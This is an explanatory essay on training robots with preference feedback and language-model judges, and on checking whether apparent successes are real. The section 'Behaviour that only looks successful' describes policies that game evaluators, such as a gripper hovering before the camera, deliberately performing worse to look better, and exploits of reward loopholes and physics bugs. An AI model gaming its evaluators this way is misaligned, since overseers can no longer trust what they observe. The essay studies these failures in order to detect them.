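In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) used comparisons made by GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to teach a backflip to a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The model received each clip as a set of numbers for 24 time steps, giving the body's velocity, rotation, height and tilt, and which feet were touching the ground. The researchers used numbers instead of video because GPT-4o and similar models were poor at interpreting fine movement in video, and slow and expensive to run on it.

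The prompt gives the model the role of the human teachers in the 2017 experiments and lists six criteria, none of which mentions the landing. The robot should turn backwards, keep its pitch angle falling and jump high. It should not spin about its other two axes, lean to one side or drift sideways. The prompt also includes a note that the pitch angle switches from −π to π partway through a flip, so that the model doesn't mistake the switch for a forward turn.

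Each query contains five pairs of clips. For each pair, the model can pick a clip, call a tie or call the two incomparable, but the prompt strongly discourages the last two answers. That may be a mistake, since ties and skipped pairs helped the four-legged robot in *B-Pref*. A full training run costs about $2.50 to $3 with this model, compared with $40 to $50 with the larger GPT-4o.

Jian and colleagues trained the robot on the learned reward, multiplied by 50, plus a hand-written reward with 13 terms, including points for turning backwards and a penalty if the body hits the ground. They also made the task easier at first. The robot learned to jump straight up before it tried to flip, began some attempts in mid-air, and weighed less in training than in the final test.

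With all this, the robot turned a full 360 degrees and landed. With the same written reward and help but no model comparisons, the average maximum rotation was 49.0 degrees. The learned reward depended on the last eight time steps and used only recent comparisons. With a memoryless reward instead, the robot reached only 57.2 degrees, and with a reward fitted to comparisons from the whole of training, it reached 39.6.

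Jian and colleagues conclude that the flip is beyond hand-written rewards, but their written reward has a loophole. In its main rotation term, a radian of backward turning adds ten times as many points as a radian of forward turning subtracts, so the robot can collect points by rocking. The robot trained without the model did learn to jump and rock its body. OpenAI's formula for the Hopper doesn't have this loophole. Yoneda and colleagues later got a real four-legged robot to flip with a written reward and a temporary helping force. The *LAPP* experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's comparisons can make up for a poor written reward, but weak evidence that a better written reward would have failed. The *LAPP* flip was also only in simulation, and the tests on a real Go2 covered walking and climbing stairs.

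A simpler experiment from the same work is more convincing because it relies on counting steps, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, including the language model's. The researchers asked for either quicker or slower steps while the robot walked at 1.5 metres per second. It took 4.54 steps per second when they asked for quicker steps, 1.67 when they asked for slower ones, and 2.78 without the language model.

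### Asking about one thing at a time

*MAPL* uses no hand-written reward. Its language model, GPT-5 mini, compares walking clips separately on how well the robot keeps to the commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. A network with one output for each criterion learns from these comparisons, and a weighted sum of the outputs gives each state a score.

The researchers tested the model's answers by comparing them with an expert's reward function on 100 pairs of clips. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the two agreed.

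| Way of asking | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One prompt, one overall choice | 63 | – | – | – |
| *LAPP*'s prompt, one overall choice | 68 | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three choices | – | 67 | 67 | 98 |
| A prompt for each criterion, asked several times | – | 88 | 76 | 98 |

Guessing would score 50, so a single overall choice contains little information. The overall choices are scored against the whole expert reward and the separate ones against its relevant parts, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable with the last two. The last two rows can be compared with each other, and there the separate prompts with repeated questions did much better on speed.

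The robot's reward is the change in the score from one step to the next:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

If the scores for three successive states are 2.0, 2.3 and 2.1, the rewards are 0.3 and −0.2. Adding 10 to every score would leave both rewards unchanged, so the arbitrary offset in a learned reward no longer matters.

*MAPL* trained a simulated Go2 on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, using 500 pairs of clips for the reward and five seeds per method. On all four terrains, the robot followed speed commands about as well as, or better than, one trained on the expert reward. *LAPP*'s comparisons failed to produce a useful policy when used without their usual hand-written reward. The separate questions explain only part of *MAPL*'s performance, because it also did substantially worse without the change-in-score formula. Someone still has to set the three weights, but that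 is less work than tuning the ten terms of the expert reward. The weight on smoothness was 0.1 for the easier terrains and 0.25 for the harder ones.

RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, uses a vision-language model to compare images instead of numbers. According to Jian and colleagues, researchers had used it only on simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole and moving objects, where each action had at most seven numbers. The method is also harder to use for walking because a single image shows little about speed.

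### Reward code that people improve

Reward functions written by a language model need to be tested. Eureka, a 2023 system, tests them using the task's own score. The language model reads the simulator's code and writes several reward functions, a program trains a policy on each, and the function whose policy scores highest becomes the starting point for the next round. This method doesn't work for tasks that have no score.

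*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with a person's judgment. In each of five rounds, the language model writes six reward functions and the program trains a policy on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the reward code for both, with a record of how each term in the rewards changed during training, and writes six more functions.

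Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons. Each round takes nine, five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the remaining five. Five rounds take 45, and choosing among the five winners takes another four. They report that *ICPL* needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning. On the Ant, for example, *ICPL* scored 12.0, while PEBBLE scored 8.5 with 15,000 comparisons.

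The two kinds of comparison are very different, though. A PEBBLE teacher compares short clips while one policy trains, whereas an *ICPL* teacher compares finished policies and waits several hours between rounds for six new ones. The scoring also favours *ICPL*, because each score is the best result from five 30-run experiments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and report that *ICPL* still leads when they average over rounds.

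In a fairer control, the model writes the same number of reward functions with no feedback. Five volunteers with no experience of the tasks made the human choices in the last column below. Higher scores are better.

| Task | No feedback | Scripted choices | Human choices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
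| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Human choices improved the scores by an average of 18 per cent, but the quadcopter accounts for most of that. Its scores are so close to zero that a tiny change amounts to a gain of 55 per cent, and their standard deviation is more than ten times that change. The average gain for the other four tasks is about 9 per cent, and on the Humanoid and the Allegro Hand it is only 1 per cent. So the scores depended mostly on the language model's knowledge of the tasks, and people's choices clearly helped only on the Ant, and perhaps on the Shadow Hand.

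People had more influence when the task was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", which had no score. The reward functions often produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. It left the ground, so it would have passed a simple success test. In the first round, the volunteer rejected this behavior and chose a robot that was trying to jump with both legs but hadn't left the ground. By the last rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its body before it jumped.

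An earlier version of the *ICPL* paper (2024) reports that 20 new volunteers each watched two videos in random order, one from *ICPL* and one from the model working without feedback, and 17 preferred *ICPL*. Random choices would produce a split that uneven only about 0.3 per cent of the time. However, a single video represented the version without feedback, and another volunteer had picked it as the best. The vote is good evidence that viewers preferred the *ICPL* jump, but it doesn't show how often further training runs would produce one as good.

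Most of the waiting for retraining disappears if the policy can already perform a range of movements. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to follow any setting of five numbers, which set its speed, its pitch and which of three gaits it uses. Given a request such as "happy", a language model proposes several settings. A person ranks the resulting walks, and a program fits the five numbers to the ranking without retraining the robot.

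The researchers tested this in simulation on five moods, using an expert's settings as the target and a script to rank the candidates. The mean squared error was 0.223, compared with 0.455 with random candidates and 0.821 when the language model chose the settings alone. The method needed as few as four queries. In user studies, people preferred its walks 76 per cent of the time. But the five numbers can describe only variations on walking, so the robot could not learn a flip from them.

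### Scoring a whole video

A model that scores videos can serve as a teacher or an evaluator. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robot arms and other robots handling objects. Each model was given the instruction and the video, and rated the outcome from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). People had checked all the reference ratings.

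Collections of robot videos contain few failures, so the researchers created some. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. One part of the benchmark, RoboArena, has 1,000 episodes that include natural failures. The table shows the average distance between a model's rating and the correct one.

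| Model | All videos | RoboArena |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 | 1.44 |

If all five ratings were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The better models beat that, but not by much on natural failures. RoboReward 8B, which the researchers trained for this task, was the most accurate overall despite its small size. General ability did not reliably predict accuracy, since GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-5. Accuracy also varied greatly with the robot and the scene. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of videos and 1.37 on another. All of these models date from 2025 or early 2026, so current ones may well do better, but an overall average would still not reliably predict accuracy on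 a new robot.

An average error also doesn't show whether a model is too generous or too strict, because it counts a false success and a false failure of the same size equally. False successes reward the robot for bad behaviour and inflate its success rate, while false failures hide real progress.

Lee and colleagues found that more accurate ratings led to better training. In simulated arm tasks, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained on its ratings was 0.83. They then trained a real arm on two tasks and tested each policy in 20 trials. The starting policy opened a drawer 10 per cent of the time. Training raised that to 90 per cent with human judgments, 80 per cent with ratings from RoboReward 8B and 45 per cent with ratings from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. For putting a toy monkey on a towel, the success rate rose from 5 per cent to 75, 50 and 10 per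 cent respectively.

### Reading a probability instead of a rating

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that some models understand a video better than their ratings suggest, because they are bad at producing numbers. Their method presents the statement that the video completes the task and asks whether it is true. It then ignores the written answer and reads off the probability that the model gives to the word "True":

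$$r = \log p(\text{True})$$

They tested this on 279 attempts by LeRobot arms, 150 successful and 129 failed. For this test, they combined the probabilities from several prompts into one score and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | Area under the curve |
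|---|---:|
| *TOPReward* with Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.965 |
| *TOPReward* with Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.939 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.930 |
| GVL with Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.728 |

Other researchers trained Robometer specifically to judge robots, while *TOPReward* needs no extra training. GVL, an older method, asks the model to write down a progress number for each frame. With 279 videos, each of the top three scores has a standard error of between 0.01 and 0.02, so Robometer and the smaller *TOPReward* model are effectively tied, and both clearly beat GVL. GVL used the same 8B model, so most of *TOPReward*'s gain over it came from changing what the model was asked.

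An experimenter can't get a pass mark from the area under the curve, even when it is good. On 150 successful videos with the correct instruction, the average of $r$ was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of only 19 per cent. With the wrong instruction it was −5.04, or 0.6 per cent. The two are easy to tell apart, but an experimenter who passed only videos above 50 per cent would probably reject most of the successes. The experimenter has to set the pass mark using videos that people have labelled, and has to score them with the same model and prompt because Chen and colleagues found that the scores are sensitive to the prompt's formatting and the choice of answer word.

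### From robot arms to flips

Nearly all of this evidence about evaluators comes from real robot arms moving objects. In those tasks the last frame is often enough to judge success, for example by showing whether a cup is on the shelf. *RoboReward*'s scale explicitly rates the final state. Rating only the final state would be useless for a flip, because a Hopper that has landed a perfect backflip looks the same at the end as one that never moved.

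Flips are also short. When Chen and colleagues compared progress estimates with Robometer's, they gave Robometer 15 evenly spaced frames per episode. In an eight-second Hopper episode, that would be about one frame every half second, so a one-second flip would appear in only two frames. An experimenter can trim the video to the flip or supply more frames, but should then measure the model's accuracy on flips again.

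For simulated walking, the closest equivalent is *MAPL*'s check of 100 pairs, which used numbers instead of video and was scored against an expert reward. However, it tested only comparisons, and a model that can tell which of two robots walks better may still approve one that walks badly.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's mistakes

An imperfect judge can still provide a useful success rate if its error rates are known. Suppose a model passes 66 per cent of real successes and 10 per cent of failures, and that it passes 50 per cent of a robot's episodes. Let $s$ be the share of real successes it passes, $f$ the share of failures it passes, and $p$ the robot's true success rate. The share of all episodes that it passes is

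$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.50 - 0.10}{0.66 - 0.10} = 0.71$$

So the true success rate is about 71 per cent. In 100 episodes, the judge would pass about 47 of the 71 successes and 3 of the 29 failures, for a total of 50.

The correction depends heavily on $f$. Suppose the researchers measured it on robots that fell over, but the new robot fails by landing on its knees, which the judge passes 40 per cent of the time. The same observed 50 per cent then implies a true rate of $0.10/0.26$, or 38 per cent. With the original error rates, an observed rate of 70 per cent would imply an impossible true rate of 107 per cent. Chance can cause this in a small sample, but in a large one it means that the error rates no longer apply. In the knee-landing example, however, the original error rates give a wrong answer that is still plausible, so the result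 doesn't reveal the error.

The formula also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by $s - f$. If the judge passes successes and failures equally often, the formula divides by zero and the verdicts contain no information. With the original figures, if people label 50 successes and 50 failures to estimate $s$ and $f$, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is about 17 points either side of 71, however many further episodes the model judges. If people labelled 100 random episodes of the new robot, the interval would be only about 9 points either side. A judge this weak saves effort only if the same labels can be reused for many robots, which requires its error rates to stay the same across those robots.

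A safer method is to check the judge on the robot under test. A person looks at a random 100 of the episodes that the model passed and a random 100 of those that it failed. If 94 of the first group and 49 of the second are real successes, the true rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.94 + 0.5 \times 0.49 = 0.715$$

This assumes nothing about how the judge performed on other robots. With a very large number of model verdicts, the interval is about 5 points either side, compared with 6 if the person had labelled 200 random episodes without the model. The improvement is small because the model rejected so many real successes, and a more accurate judge would narrow the interval much more.

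The correction may be unnecessary when the aim is only to find out which of two robots is better. If the judge has the same error rates for both, the better robot will have the higher observed success rate on average. But the gap between them shrinks. True rates of 50 and 70 per cent become observed rates of 38 and 49 per cent, so detecting the difference takes roughly three times as many episodes. If one robot's failures look more like successes than the other's do, the worse robot can have the higher observed rate.

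### The same model as teacher and evaluator

The main argument for using models is that they cost less than human teachers. A *LAPP* run costs about $3, while a person would need about 56 hours to make the comparisons for PEBBLE's hardest arm task. Other laboratories can also reuse a model, as they can a scripted teacher, as long as the model is still available.

But the savings in human effort are smaller than they appear. People still had to choose which numbers *LAPP*'s model would receive, explain what each one meant and list what a good flip should do. Those instructions are close to a reward function without the weights. They help when the goal is easy to describe but the trade-offs are hard to quantify, and much less when people can recognize a good movement but can't describe it.

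Using the same model as teacher and evaluator removes an important check. If the model can't distinguish a landing on the feet from a landing on the knees, it won't teach the robot to prefer the feet, and it will accept a landing on the knees as a success. An error rate measured on other robots would miss this problem, because training with the model has made the errors it can't detect more common. Evaluating with a different model should help, but two models with similar training, or given the same incomplete set of numbers, could miss the same errors.

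The better experiments here avoid this by measuring success some other way. Jian and colleagues measured the angle of the flip and counted steps, *MAPL* measured errors in speed, and twenty people who had not taken part in training judged the *ICPL* jump. For simulated flips, a program could first check the rotation and the landing. A vision-language model could then sort thousands of successful flips by how controlled they look, and people could judge a random sample from the whole range, including those the model ranked lowest.

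## Behaviour that only looks successful

People can approve a failed movement just as models can, and a learned reward or a simulator can also be wrong in a way that makes a failure look like a success. The three problems have different signs and need different tests:

| Source of the error | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can't see the failure | The behaviour looks right from only one camera | Use another view or read the simulator's state |
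| The learned reward depends on the wrong features | The learned return rises far above that of good recorded behaviour | Have people compare the new behaviour with the old |
| The simulated physics is wrong | The robot moves faster or higher than its motors could drive it | Use a smaller time step, another physics engine or a real robot |

### The gripper in front of the camera

In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

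The robot didn't need to know anything about the camera or the people watching. Hovering in the right place won comparisons, so training made it more common. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of failure mathematically. They assume that a person who sees a video $o$ judges it by the average return of everything that might have happened:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

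Here $G(s)$ is the true return of the events $s$, and $B(s \mid o)$ is how likely the person thinks those events are, given the video.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. From the front, a grasp and a hovering gripper look the same, and people think this view shows a grasp 80 per cent of the time, so both are worth 0.8 to them. Suppose also that the robot's real attempts succeed half the time, and that people can see when it drops the object.

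| Behaviour | True average | Apparent average, front camera | Apparent average with a side camera |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tries to grasp | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Hovers in front | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

With only the front camera, training favours hovering. More comparisons won't help, because even an unlimited number would still fit the reward to how good each behaviour looks from the front. The side camera reverses the ranking.

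Lang and colleagues also describe a less obvious failure, in which a policy performs somewhat worse in order to look better. For example, a robot with a secure grasp might waste time turning the object towards the camera. They prove that if what people see depends only on the state, and training on people's choices produces a policy that isn't truly the best, then people overestimate that policy more than the best one, or the policy sacrifices performance for appearance in this way.

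In a simulator, a program can check a grasp directly by reading the contact forces on the fingers and testing whether the object rises with the gripper. It's best to keep at least one view or measurement out of training, because if the teacher uses every camera view, the robot may find a position that looks right in all of them.

Checking only the final state can also miss failures. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-arm policies on simulated household tasks, using programs that checked every step against written safety rules. Between 6 and 21 per cent of the successful runs broke a rule, for example by spilling or hitting something on the way. Some policies without extra training on these tasks appeared 78 to 83 per cent safe, mainly because they often touched nothing. When they did engage with an object, they broke a rule 30 to 54 per cent of the time.

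### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Better cameras don't help if the robot learns the wrong reward from what the teacher saw. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to 52,326 scripted comparisons on each of three simulated arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. The table shows how often the reward correctly predicted held-out comparisons and how often the trained policies succeeded, averaged over three seeds.

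| Task | Correct predictions | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On the reaching task, the bad policy had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward had only 3.4. The failure therefore came from the learned reward, not the optimiser.

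In the feeding task, let $y$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. A sensible reward is $-|y|$, which is highest at the mouth. But nearly all the training clips showed the spoon in front of the mouth, where $-|y|$ equals $y$. A reward of $y$ would therefore predict almost every comparison correctly, but it would be highest when the spoon was behind the person's head. The fitted reward made much the same mistake, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

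On the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in good clips, so the network gave it a small reward. The trained robot folded its arm and spun very fast, which turned the small reward into a large one. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the reward's inputs greatly improved the policy. The same approach didn't help with feeding, because the reward for that task has to depend on the spoon's position.

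Training can also fail when the reward network lacks an input it needs. When the network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. A policy trained with the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the robot had enough information to do the task. The failure occurred because the reward network couldn't learn what the teacher cared about without observing the food.

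Rewards that scored higher on held-out comparisons didn't reliably train better policies. With noisy labels, some rewards with 99.5 per cent accuracy trained worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent. The held-out clips came from the same kind of behaviour as the training clips, so they didn't include any fast spinning.

These experiments collected all the comparisons before training the policy. The obvious remedy is to ask people about the new behaviour, as with the endless Pong rallies, but Tien and colleagues explored this only briefly. They also tried penalising behaviour that differed from the training clips, but this made performance worse because the robot learned to exploit the network that calculated the penalty. Methods such as STAR and PAWS have benefited from staying close to recorded behaviour, so the idea can help, depending on how the penalty works.

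### Looking inside the reward

An experimenter can look for such mistakes before training a policy by using a saliency map, which shows how strongly the reward responds to a small change in each input. On the reaching task, the map showed that the reward wrongly increased as the arm moved further from the target along one axis.

Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps to examine their grid reward. The robot covers the goal on reaching it, so the correct rule has to compare the pictures before and after a move. The maps showed that the reward depended almost entirely on the second picture. The researchers suspected that it depended only on whether a goal was visible, and tested this with edited pictures. When they added a second goal and put the robot on one of the two, the reward was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it was negative.

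Blurring one part of an Atari screen at a time shows which parts a learned reward responds to. In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward responded most to the score display. In Breakout it responded most to the ball, because the displayed score doesn't change until one step after the point. Blurring the score is a useful check for whether the learned reward relies on it, but the effect on the reward doesn't show how much worse a policy will perform without it. Removing Seaquest's score made the learned reward much noisier, yet a policy trained on that reward scored 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible.

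A robot simulator makes it easy to test a reward by editing the scene. For the feeding task, an experimenter could move the spoon from 30 centimetres in front of the mouth to 30 centimetres behind it and plot the reward, which should peak at the mouth. This takes seconds, but somebody has to think of the right test, and a reward that passes it may have another flaw.

### Asking teachers for reasons

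Another option is to collect better information from the start. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the program splits its description of each clip into a part that points along that vector and a part that doesn't. Training makes the first part explain the choice. In the stricter version of the method, it also makes the second part contribute equally to both clips.

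The experiment used a robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube was always the same colour. The test then swapped the colours. The table gives the percentage of comparisons predicted correctly by rewards trained on camera images.

| Training | Picking, original colours | Picking, swapped | Pulling, original colours | Pulling, swapped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
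| One task, no reasons | 83.3 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 5.3 |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 86.7 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 58.7 |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 98.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

The reward trained on one task usually scored the wrong cube higher after the swap, so it had learned colour instead of size. Training on four tasks helped because the larger cube was red in two and blue in the other two. Adding reasons nearly eliminated the problem.

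Reasons helped much less with simulator states than with images. With states, reasons raised the accuracy for picking from 70.7 to 77.3 per cent but lowered it for pulling from 90.7 to 86.0 per cent. Programs wrote all the comparisons and reasons, whereas real teachers may give incomplete reasons or may not know why one flip looks better than another. Still, Hwang and colleagues found that reasons helped even when only a quarter of the comparisons had them, so a teacher wouldn't have to explain every choice.

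### Exploiting the physics

A simulated robot can also satisfy the teacher and earn a high reward by doing something physically impossible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly modify a set of designs and keep those with the best scores.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim or jump. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly, because errors in the simple integration method gave them free energy. Some jumpers knocked two of their corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. In a later project with soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies. Evolution produced tiny robots that sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them back out made them vibrate and drift across the floor.

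The developers of these old simulators fixed the bugs, but modern engines still approximate contact. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also repeats whatever earns more reward, so it may learn movements that are physically impossible. People may even prefer these movements if they look impressive.

An energy check can catch many such errors. A 5-kilogram robot that rises 2 metres gains $5 \times 9.81 \times 2 = 98$ joules of potential energy. If it started at rest with no loaded springs, and its motors did only 40 joules of work, the other 58 joules came from an error. Another simple test is to repeat the run with half the time step, since a physically valid jump should change very little.

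Strange behaviour isn't always an exploit. Researchers looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. One simulated robot turned over and walked on its elbows, which broke no physical law.

### How accurate simulated landings are

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared physics engines with measurements of real collisions. For the first comparison, they tuned each engine's friction and contact settings to match 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a table. The average position error was 13.5 per cent of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9 per cent in Bullet and 25.1 per cent in MuJoCo, whose contacts were too soft and lasted too long. All three engines reproduced some tosses poorly, and a small error in a bounce could leave the simulated cube resting on a different face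 from the real one.

They then compared Drake and MuJoCo against 22 jumps by Cassie, a real two-legged robot. They left out Bullet because it doesn't directly model the inertia of Cassie's motors and gearboxes. They started each simulation just before landing and applied the torques measured on the real robot. Both engines reproduced the main motion well, including how quickly the body slowed down, and MuJoCo had the lower error this time. Both were less accurate when Cassie landed on the back of its feet, because the simulated feet twisted too much.

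This is encouraging for simulated flips, but the comparison covered only 50 milliseconds around each impact. A Hopper has to stay up for much longer than that, and a small error at landing could make it fall.

### Checks in order of cost

The easiest check is to watch the episode from a second camera. If the experimenter saved the robot's positions, a program can show the same episode from any angle without running the policy again.

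Changing the friction and mass takes a little more work because the policy has to run again, but it doesn't need retraining. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) test four-legged robots with different friction, loads, motor delays and sensor noise. They combine eight measures, such as stability and motor power, with a geometric mean so that one very bad result lowers the combined score more than it would in an ordinary average. With equal weights, seven scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a geometric mean of 0.68.

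Testing in a second physics engine takes more work because someone has to rebuild the robot in it. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), researchers trained a humanoid to stand up in Isaac Lab and tested it in MuJoCo. They counted a recovery only if the robot's centre of mass stayed above 0.85 metres for a second with little vertical movement, so that a brief bounce wouldn't count. The robot recovered every time when it wasn't pushed, but with pushes of more than 100 newtons, it recovered less than a quarter of the time from sitting or lying on its back.

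A policy can fail in the second engine because of a setting there. According to *SKooP* (2026), Isaac Gym gives motors no rotor inertia by default, and using the same value in MuJoCo causes failure. So it makes sense to first try a policy that is known to work. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) supports this for simulators that are neural networks. Their accuracy at predicting the robot's next movements didn't show which ones could train a walking policy, but running an established walking policy in each one did.

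Running more seeds should usually come before testing in a second physics engine. *PhySA* (2026), which aims to make humanoid movement smoother, reports a 59.5 per cent reduction in joint acceleration from one MuJoCo run. Three further MuJoCo runs averaged only 7.2 per cent, so most of the apparent improvement disappeared before the engine changed. Three runs in Isaac averaged 2.2 per cent. Neither average reduction was statistically significant.

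Testing on real hardware is the most expensive check and can break the robot, so it comes last. *Booster Lab* (2026) tests humanoid policies in MuJoCo, then in Webots, another simulator, and only then on the robot. Even a demonstration on hardware may not measure much. *AGILE* (2026) reports that all five of its humanoid tasks worked on real robots, but it could judge those results only qualitatively because it had no motion-capture system.

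### Does simulated success predict real success?

Several recent projects have compared how the same policies score in simulation and in the real world, mostly on robot arms. They usually report a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the real scores plotted against the simulated ones form a rising straight line. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) are large simulated benchmarks, while *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs a particular real scene in simulation.

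| Source | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | Success on general manipulation | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | Success on all tasks | 0.74 |
| *DREAM* | Success on two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |

The *MolmoSpaces* result is strong evidence for picking, since the real scores came from 752 tasks. The *DREAM* figures look even better but come from only three policies. With three pairs of scores, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.98 in strength, positive or negative, about one time in eight.

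Simulated success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. In *DREAM*, they were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, although they ranked the policies correctly. The correlation can also be high despite large errors on individual tasks. In *X2Real*, one policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts but never in simulation. Peng and colleagues found partial agreement on safety between their simulator and a real robot arm, and concluded that simulation is a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems.

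When choosing between policies, their order matters most. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses a measure called mean maximum rank violation. A policy's violation is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it. The measure is the average violation over all the policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80, 60 and 50 per cent of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two. The violations are 20, 20 and 0 percentage points, for an average of about 13. Swapping policies with nearly equal success rates would give a much lower average.

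Some simulator rankings are less reliable. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared five saved policies' results in the SimplerEnv simulator with their published results on real robots. The rank correlation was 0.60, which means the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly if there were no ties.

There is less evidence for legged robots. Wu and colleagues compared their policy with three others on a real Unitree Go2. The simulated score ranked the four policies in the same order as their survival under sideways pulls (18, 11, 8 and 7 out of 20), but the second and third swapped places on slippery stairs. A policy can also complete its tasks but perform them less well than in simulation. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one policy completed its tasks on all seven real humanoids, but every robot followed speed commands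 less accurately than in simulation, by amounts that varied greatly between robots.

None of these studies measures the correlation for flips. The drone that learned loops from comparisons also flew them in the real world, but without a count of failed flights, its simulated success rate cannot be compared with a real one.
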